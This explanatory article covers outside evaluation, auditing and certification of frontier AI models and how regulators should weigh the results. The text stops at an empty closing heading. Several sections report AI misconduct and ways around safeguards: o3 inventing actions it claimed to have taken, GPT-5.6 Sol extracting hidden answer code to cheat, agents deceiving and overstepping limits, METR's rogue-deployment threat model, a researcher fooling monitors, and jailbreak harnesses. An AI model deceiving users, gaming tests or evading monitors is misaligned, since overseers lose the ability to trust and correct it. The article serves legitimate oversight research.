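# Third-party evaluation and certification of frontier AI models and its effect on regulators' risk judgements

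## What is third-party evaluation of a frontier AI model?

In a third-party evaluation of a frontier AI model, an organisation other than the developer or its ordinary contractors tests or reviews one of the most capable AI systems, or the company that develops it. Nonprofits, specialist firms, academics and government institutes do this work. They look for signs that a model could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or acting against the intentions of the people who run it. Regulators and developers use the results when they form a risk judgement, which is the probability and severity of harm that they assign to a model and act on.

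### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing. Legislators tend to prefer thresholds in computing power, revenue or spending, which are easier to administer and easier for companies to predict. But these are proxies for ability, and they become outdated. Early rules counted the computation used in the first phase of training, while developers have since drawn more of their gains from later training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A threshold based on general ability also has a gap, since a narrow model trained on biological data could be dangerous and still score badly on general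 tests.

The same paper uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or describes the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. Verification is narrower and means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit usually involves both. A qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims, so that others can rely on the company's statements or know that it meets a stated standard. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information. They wrote that frontier AI auditing, by this definition, did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted one or two reviews as early examples at their lowest level of assurance.

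Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a model or developer meets a stated requirement. It needs stronger science than an evaluation does, because people will act on a certificate without reading the evidence behind it. After its first year of work, the UK government's AI Security Institute judged the science too immature for certification. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses, which falls well short of confident assurance that the system is safe. In autumn 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) still reported open questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field.

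### What evaluators examine

Much of the work concerns dangerous capabilities. A typical example is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. According to *Latest from the FMF*, an update from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, the test addresses whether frontier models could enable malicious actors to do dangerous virology. To test hacking ability, the AI Security Institute often uses "capture the flag" exercises. Testers give the model a set of software tools and a target computer system, and the model succeeds if it finds a "flag" hidden in that system. A program can score the result, so testers can run many exercises at different levels of difficulty.

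Evaluators test whether a model can help with an attack and, separately, whether an attacker could get it to do so. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, and evaluators test these safeguards by trying to defeat them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for overseeing AI, used small specialised models to search automatically for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. It found jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in every frontier system it tried. SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, so that it can learn what the model could do for someone who had got past the safeguards.

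A model's tendencies are what it does when nobody is asking for anything harmful. Evaluators worry most about deception, which can occur in ordinary use. When Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 before its release, the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken to fulfil a user's request, a behaviour that capability tests are not designed to detect.

Evaluators have also begun to examine the companies that develop the models. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, ran a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment", in which agents working inside a company escape its staff's control. METR's *Why donate?* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. The case for examining a company's practices is that the same model may be tolerable in one company and dangerous in another. According to Apollo Research's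 *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the difference can depend, for example, on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it runs the model and on how its staff respond to worrying behaviour. Such reviews were rare when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field. They knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

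These results alone are not enough to judge risk. The AI Security Institute says a test score becomes an assessment of risk only with a detailed account of how the capability could lead to harm, for example how skill at coding could lead to a successful attack on a power grid. It has also found that a model's performance varies greatly from one area of cyber security to another, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

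### The gap between developer and regulator

A developer knows far more about its model than a regulator does. Its staff trained the model, saw the internal test results and know which safeguards are running. The regulator starts from what the company publishes, which has been limited. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites an index that scored 14 major developers on their public disclosure in 2024. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for what the company did to reduce them.

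Full publication would not be a sensible remedy. Anthropic points out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the relevant information would be useful to malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. An intermediary is appealing because it can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion.

The developer also gains from a favourable verdict. It is competing on capability and speed, and at the same time deciding whether its own product is too risky to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early. They add a second problem that has nothing to do with bad faith: people in a close-knit team tend to censor their own doubts, and no single company can foresee all the ways in which outsiders will use or abuse its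 model. (Their long list of co-authors includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who stand to gain if auditing spreads. The argument about incentives applies to them as well, though it does not make the diagnosis wrong.)

Developers also have some control over the evidence. When they let outsiders see non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what becomes public. A regulator who reads a favourable outside report may therefore learn only about the part of the model that the developer was content to have examined. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues want the terms of each outside test disclosed, including how long the testers had, whether the developer paid them and what they were free to say. They cite the assessment of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath,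 a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but Epoch disclosed this only when OpenAI announced o3's results.

### First, second and third parties

In first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. In second-party evaluation, it hires a contractor to do so. In third-party evaluation, outsiders test the model, which Bommasani and colleagues claim has three strengths. The first is scale, because thousands of people are willing to look for faults in AI models, far more than any company employs or hires to do this. The second is diversity. Developers' staff come mostly from certain places and backgrounds, often very different from those of the people a faulty model would hurt most, and a wider range of testers will find problems the staff overlook. The third is independence, which Bommasani and colleagues describe as a lack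 of commercial and contractual entanglement with developers.

These claims hold best for people who test products that anyone can use, and even those testers have faced obstacles. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for it. Far fewer evaluators see non-public information. Brundage and colleagues say that nonprofits and government institutes probably have a few hundred full-time staff who focus on evaluating frontier AI for safety. Their diversity is also limited. The eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, are all in the United States or the United Kingdom. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism,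 a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI safety.

Independence is the hardest of the three to combine with useful access, because an evaluator who wants to see confidential material generally has to sign a contract with the developer. Evaluators have settled on a lower standard of independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for no frontier developer to own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and for no payment to depend on the findings. A developer may still pay for the evaluation under these conditions. An evaluator paid on these terms is a third party by the Forum's standard but looks much more like a second-party contractor by California's. Current usage follows the Forum, so a regulator can learn rather little about who paid from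 the label "third-party".

### Who does the work

The main private organisations are small and funded in quite different ways. METR is funded by donations, including money from the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. It takes no money from AI companies but makes extensive use of free access to their models. Apollo Research specialises in deception and "scheming", where a model covertly pursues aims of its own. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that it generally asks clients for a fair market price, which never depends on the result. In January 2026 it left its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) announced venture investment to build monitoring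 products, with philanthropy still funding part of its research.

Transluce relies mostly on philanthropy. When it last appealed for donors on the site Manifund, about a fifth of its funding was earned income. SecureBio asks some developers to cover the costs of an assessment, takes no money from others, and discloses which developers pay. It also works for governments. SecureBio (2026) announced a three-year role in building biological threat evaluations for the European AI Office, following an earlier award from the United States.

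The two leading government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has £66 million a year, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has much less. Brundage and colleagues count more than 100 technical staff at AISI, compared with perhaps 15 to 20 people at Apollo Research and between 21 and 50 at METR. The public and private sides overlap heavily. METR, Transluce and SecureBio all work under contract for the European AI Office, so a regulator that wants a second opinion on a developer's outside evaluation may end up asking the same few people.

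### From 2023 to the founding of AVERI

In early 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a California nonprofit, access to GPT-4 before its release. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. According to OpenAI's published account, ARC found that the versions it tested could not. By May ARC was writing a standard for dangerous-capability evaluations aimed at the leading companies, according to *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023). ARC's evaluation team later became METR.

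In September 2023, developers began to publish policies on how they would test their models for severe risks and what they would do about the results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Britain's institute started work in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. In its first year it tested four released language models, ran several pre-release tests, and began joint testing with the American institute that is now CAISI.

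These early exercises mostly tested a finished or nearly finished model shortly before launch. In 2025 some evaluations became broader. METR reviewed the reasoning and evidence behind Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage the company's work. METR also read an unredacted version of one of the safety documents, so it could tell the public whether the deletions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first real audits. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the same year. In December eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which issued a first common standard on access, transparency and independence.

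On 15 January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants all frontier developers to undergo external audits. Fortune (2026) summed up its founding idea as that AI companies should not grade their own homework. AVERI considers itself mainly a think tank. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it would run pilot audits to demonstrate how auditing can be done and leave most audits to others. It ran one of these pilots for Google DeepMind without payment (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). AVERI does not accept money from frontier companies or their executives, but it does accept free use of the companies' models.

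By the autumn of 2026 the leading companies were giving outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

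## How is an outside evaluation carried out, and how much do evaluators see?

An outside evaluator usually tests a model remotely, over days or weeks, on questions it has agreed with the developer. In September 2026, for example, METR had ten business days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release (METR, 2026). Its staff used an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model and receive its replies. They ran five tasks and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. Larger evaluations take more time and evidence, but most follow roughly this order.

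### Agreeing the question

METR examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not check the model against any threshold in Anthropic's policies or try to assess its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. These limits matter to regulators because a finding about research speed is almost no evidence about whether a model would deceive its users.

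An outsider may also check the developer's own work. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which records practice among the large developers, outsiders can confirm a company's evaluations, test the same safety claims by different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the company lacks. Supplying staff is closer to contract work than to scrutiny. Confirming an evaluation can mean rerunning the tests, reviewing their design, or checking the reasoning that led from the results to the release decision. An assessor who reruns a test may find that a small change in the prompt changes the score. Someone who reviews the design might notice that a "capture the flag" exercise rewards puzzle-solving more than real hacking ability, but would miss a fault that appears only when the test runs.

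OpenAI had outside assessors review its own experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. OpenAI was testing whether a malicious actor could retrain the model to make it dangerous in biology or hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outsiders had the infrastructure to run such experiments. The assessors therefore spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods and results. OpenAI changed its retraining process in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

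For some risks, it is hard to agree even on what question to ask. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies also seldom make standardised claims about this that an outsider could prove true or false. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has got ahead of the science.

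### Access

The evaluator and the developer then agree on what the evaluator may see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access to a model.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its replies, sometimes along with the chain of thought, which is the text in which the model reasons before it answers. This is enough to prove that a model has a dangerous ability if the model demonstrates it, for example by writing a working cyberattack. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompts and tools the evaluator tried. The evaluator can often tell from the chain of thought whether the model was unable to do the task or was declining to. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer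 any request, also helps. If that version fails too, the evaluator can largely rule out that refusals were hiding the ability.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each possible next piece of text. Without log-probabilities, an evaluator can estimate how often a model gives a dangerous answer only by asking it repeatedly. Log-probabilities make this estimate less noisy, so the evaluator is less likely to miss something the model does only rarely.

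White-box access is full access to the model, including its internal activity and the ability to train it further. An evaluator can then check whether a little extra training would bring out a dangerous skill that prompting does not. This matters most if someone might steal the model, because a thief could do the same training without having to get past the developer's filters. Even with this access, the evaluator cannot rule out every hidden ability, because they will have tried only some of the ways to bring one out.

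Evaluators also need time, and information about the model's training, safeguards and internal test results. They have been given anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to design new tests or repeat a surprising result. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators often had only black-box access and had no way to verify much of what developers told them. Evaluators placed inside a company, as Anthropic has allowed since October 2026, see considerably more.

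Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts for a project that Google supported. It lists model theft, stolen login details and access that persists after the evaluation among the dangers. Even log-probabilities can help a competitor work out a model's size and architecture.

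Evaluators can reduce these risks. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on that evaluation can see what the model writes. A more technical solution is the secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that can hide the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report trials of enclaves with Anthropic and AISI, so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

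### Building the test and drawing out the model's ability

Current models can use tools and work through a task in many steps, so an evaluator has to build an environment for them to work in. This includes the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and controls when it can retry. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is largely about harnesses, because an evaluator using a poor one may miss an ability the model has. In OpenAI's hacking tests, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed the earlier stages of a long task and kept the relevant parts available to the model.

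The token limit can affect a model's score as much as the harness does. When AISI raised the limit in its simulated computer networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI advises evaluators to report a score that is still rising in this way as a lower bound on what the model can do.

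How hard an evaluator should push a model depends on the claim being tested. OpenAI recommends testing a model's capabilities with the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably build. For comparisons between models, it recommends using the same tasks, scoring and budget, even though a shared harness may understate what some models can do. A test of safeguards should match the attacker it is meant to simulate. AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that automatically applied it to the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. If they had tried only simple prompts, they could have supported only a much narrower claim about the safeguards.

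This advice comes from OpenAI, whose models the evaluators are testing. Following most of it would make those models look more capable, and therefore more dangerous. That is against OpenAI's immediate interest, which makes the advice easier to trust. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own product, and leaves open how to test a model's tendencies. The Frontier Model Forum also wrote from the developers' side. It lets developers decide when and how deeply outsiders test, and it does not cover audits or legal compliance checks.

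### Scoring

A score can be too high because the model saw the answers in training, or because it exploited a flaw in the test. It can be too low because the model refused, because the task was impossible, or because the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly. OpenAI wants evaluators to check samples for all of these problems every time. It cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which the model at first appeared able to do tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers discounted successes that came from exploiting flaws.

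In June 2026 the same problem made a later evaluation almost impossible to score. METR (2026) was measuring the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

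| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Those other scores came from OpenAI, so METR's answer to the central question relied partly on the developer's own numbers. METR disclosed this, but someone who read only the conclusion would not know it.

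### The developer's check

The developer reads the draft before publication to correct mistakes and protect trade secrets. Its contract with the evaluator may give it much wider powers. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors must get written approval before they publish, and anything they discover by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information.

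OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the review would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

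Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic held a similar veto over their work. The three METR researchers had read only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic redacted none of their review. But it redacted a great deal from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. This time METR had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

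### The four AI Assurance Levels

Evaluations vary so much in access, time and editorial control that two favourable reports may deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. Each level indicates how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether favourable or unfavourable, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

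| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access to several versions of one system; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
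| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access to key systems; logs, computing records, safety documents and interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training | Collusion, or deception that reaches the monitoring equipment |
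| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware supply chains |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they gather direct evidence, for instance by rerunning some of the company's tests and checking that the system they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they follow major decisions as the company makes them, and a certificate is no longer valid once something important changes. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

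The levels are meant to prevent "abstraction errors", where an auditor is right about one part of a company and readers apply the finding to the whole. For example, an auditor might examine a well-behaved public product while staff use a riskier model internally. The company might add a tool or loosen a filter a week after the audit. Components that are safe separately might be dangerous in combination, as when a harness chains together many harmless-looking steps. Or the public service might be secure while the stored weights are easy to steal.

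Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI because auditors can already do it, it costs least, and it provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. They estimate very roughly that it costs $300,000 to $600,000, compared with $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million a year for the higher levels. They propose AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, where the risks are greatest and an AAL-1 audit of one system provides little evidence about the company's other activities. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

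The baseline therefore partly reflects what auditors can manage. By their own account, the lower levels suit less severe risks, and an auditor at AAL-1 cannot detect any intentional concealment. A regulator worried about catastrophic misuse and relying on an AAL-1 audit would have to trust that the company had not hidden evidence of that risk.

### A worked example: METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried to assess several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, METR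 wrote a public report on the industry.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could escape the staff's control in a rogue deployment. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

METR assessed the agents' means, that is, what they were able to do. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When results were easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

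METR judged motive mainly from real incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately, and from cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to benchmarks of bad tendencies or to staged demonstrations. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

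The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The best models had to reason in words to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read their reasoning would probably notice a plot. Monitoring systems had caught many instances of bad behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Had the monitors also been reading the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR inferred that models of the time, which had to plan in writing, would find it very hard to do the same undetected.

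METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a serious effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected this reassurance to weaken substantially within months. The finding applies to the models of early 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise that ran from August to October.

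The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication and could have non-public information about themselves redacted or anonymised. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR itself judged what was important, and the redactions removed a number of interesting supporting details without a note. METR also admitted that it needs good relations with the companies, that it had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

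Any company could also withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its information, even after seeing where the findings were heading, and the public would never have learned that it had joined. The exercise resembled AAL-2 in scope, since it covered how companies used and monitored their models, but its one-month window and its reliance on what the companies chose to provide were closer to AAL-1.

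### What reports leave out

A regulator cannot weigh the results of even a sound test without knowing how the evaluators ran it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of 23 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of the time. At least one report wholly or partly met each of 16 criteria, and none met the other seven. No developer fully described how it elicited the model's capabilities, or specified what results would have shown its conclusions to be wrong.

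Such details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on an early form of the Virology Capabilities Test that required one correct answer. When SecureBio tested them in the harder format it recommends, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden progress in a dangerous skill. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

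Evaluation reports gave much less information about the conditions evaluators worked under than about the tests themselves. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it. It was 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the developer chose and paid them. Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators publish an "audit card" with this information, along with their expertise and background and any independent review of their methods.

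These figures describe an earlier period, and METR at least has since improved on the weakest points. Its 2026 reports state what access it had, whether it was paid and what the developer could delete. The remaining gaps are more often in the evidence itself. Readers of the November assessment of Anthropic know who could redact what and why, but they cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

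## How much should a test result change a belief about risk?

A test result is evidence of danger only to the extent that dangerous models produce it more often than safe ones do. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10% becomes 1 to 9:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

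The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, while a higher ratio raises the estimate of risk and a lower one reduces it. A test is informative if its results have ratios far from 1. The starting odds come from the prior, which is the probability of danger the regulator assigned before seeing the result. Regulators and developers may start from different priors, but they update them with the same arithmetic.

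### Two tests and one decision

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and will approve it only if the risk is below 5%. A test flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22. This changes the odds of danger from 1 to 9 to about 1 to 40, a risk of 2.4%, and the regulator approves the model. If the model fails, the ratio is 0.80/0.10, or 8, and the risk rises to 47%.

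Test B raises false alarms just as often but flags only 20% of dangerous models. The table shows what would happen if the regulator ran each test on 1,000 such models, of which 100 were dangerous.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Safe models flagged | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Risk after a pass | 20 of 830, or 2.4% | 80 of 890, or 9% |
| Risk after a fail | 80 of 170, or 47% | 20 of 110, or 18% |

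Suppose Test A catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If safe models are nine times as common as dangerous ones, a model that fails the test has about a 47% chance of being dangerous. This is much lower than the 80% catch rate because the test flags about nine safe models for every eight dangerous ones.

Test B can raise or lower the risk estimate slightly, but the estimate stays above 5% either way, so the regulator would refuse the model with or without the test. Test B therefore has no value to this regulator.

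The value of information is how much seeing a result is expected to reduce the loss from a decision. A 5% threshold implies that approving a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as refusing a safe one, since the two expected losses are equal at 5%. If refusing one safe model counts as a loss of 1, the loss with no test is 900, because the regulator refuses all 1,000 models, 900 of them wrongly. With Test A, it wrongly refuses 90 safe models and approves 20 dangerous ones, for a loss of 90 + (20 × 19), or 470. Test A reduces the loss by 430, or 0.43 per model, and the regulator should pay up to the equivalent of that much for it. A perfect test would be worth 0.9 per model.

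All of Test A's value here comes from allowing the regulator to release safe models it would otherwise have held back, though the test also lets through 20 dangerous ones. A regulator with a prior of 3% would approve by default, so a test could help only by stopping a release. Even Test B has some value for that regulator, because a fail would raise its risk estimate to 5.8%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the general rule that a favourable result justifies approval only if its likelihood ratio is no higher than 1/(cost ratio × prior odds). In this example, that limit is 1/(19 × 1/9), or 0.47. A pass on Test A has a ratio well below 0.47, but a pass on Test B has a ratio of 0.89. Seven passes on independent tests like B would together be enough, but real tests often share weaknesses, and a dangerous model that passes one may pass the others for the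 same reason.

This calculation covers one decision with known error rates. A weak result can also help a regulator decide what to monitor or test next. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) warns that no single measure captures the several dimensions of an evaluation's informational value. It recommends choosing the least burdensome evaluation when the differences in value are negligible. But a result that could not change any decision has no value on any of these dimensions, however easy it was to obtain.

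### What a clean record leaves open

Many safety tests consist of a long series of trials, such as harmful requests that the model should refuse. If the model fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for medical statistics in 1983.

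A thousand trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would fail about 100 times a day, but it would have a 90% chance of passing all thousand trials. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure.

The 95% confidence level means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It is not the probability that this model's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on the prior. The daily figure assumes that the trials resemble the million daily uses. If the trials were deliberate attacks, the 0.3% applies to each attack, and attacks may be a small share of daily use.

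Treating test prompts as independent is another strong assumption. Test designers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that handles one version well will probably handle the rest. Kaur works through a case with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same template. A thousand prompts then carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. When an expert tries a hundred attacks and adjusts each one based on the last, the whole series counts as one trial.

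Clean results quickly become weaker evidence of safety as failures become rarer. Kaur compares a model with a given harm rate to one with half that rate, using 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the safer model. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so the regulator learns very little.

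Kaur also considers a regulator who starts from even odds and judges releasing an unsafe model to be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. To approve release, this regulator would need 915 clean prompts if the worrying rate were 1%, about 9,200 if it were 0.1%, and about 92,000 if it were 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. Public benchmarks can therefore support conclusions about common failures, but they are far too small for rare ones.

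Adding more prompts is an inefficient remedy. One failure by a skilled attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones would provide as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real campaign. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would be much weaker evidence. A high success rate is therefore a poor guide to how informative an attack is.

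Developers could publish these bounds with almost no extra work, since they already have the counts of harmful results and trials. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures for frontier models and found only one measure with exact figures for both. Statistical reporting is also rare outside safety testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

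### Does the test predict use?

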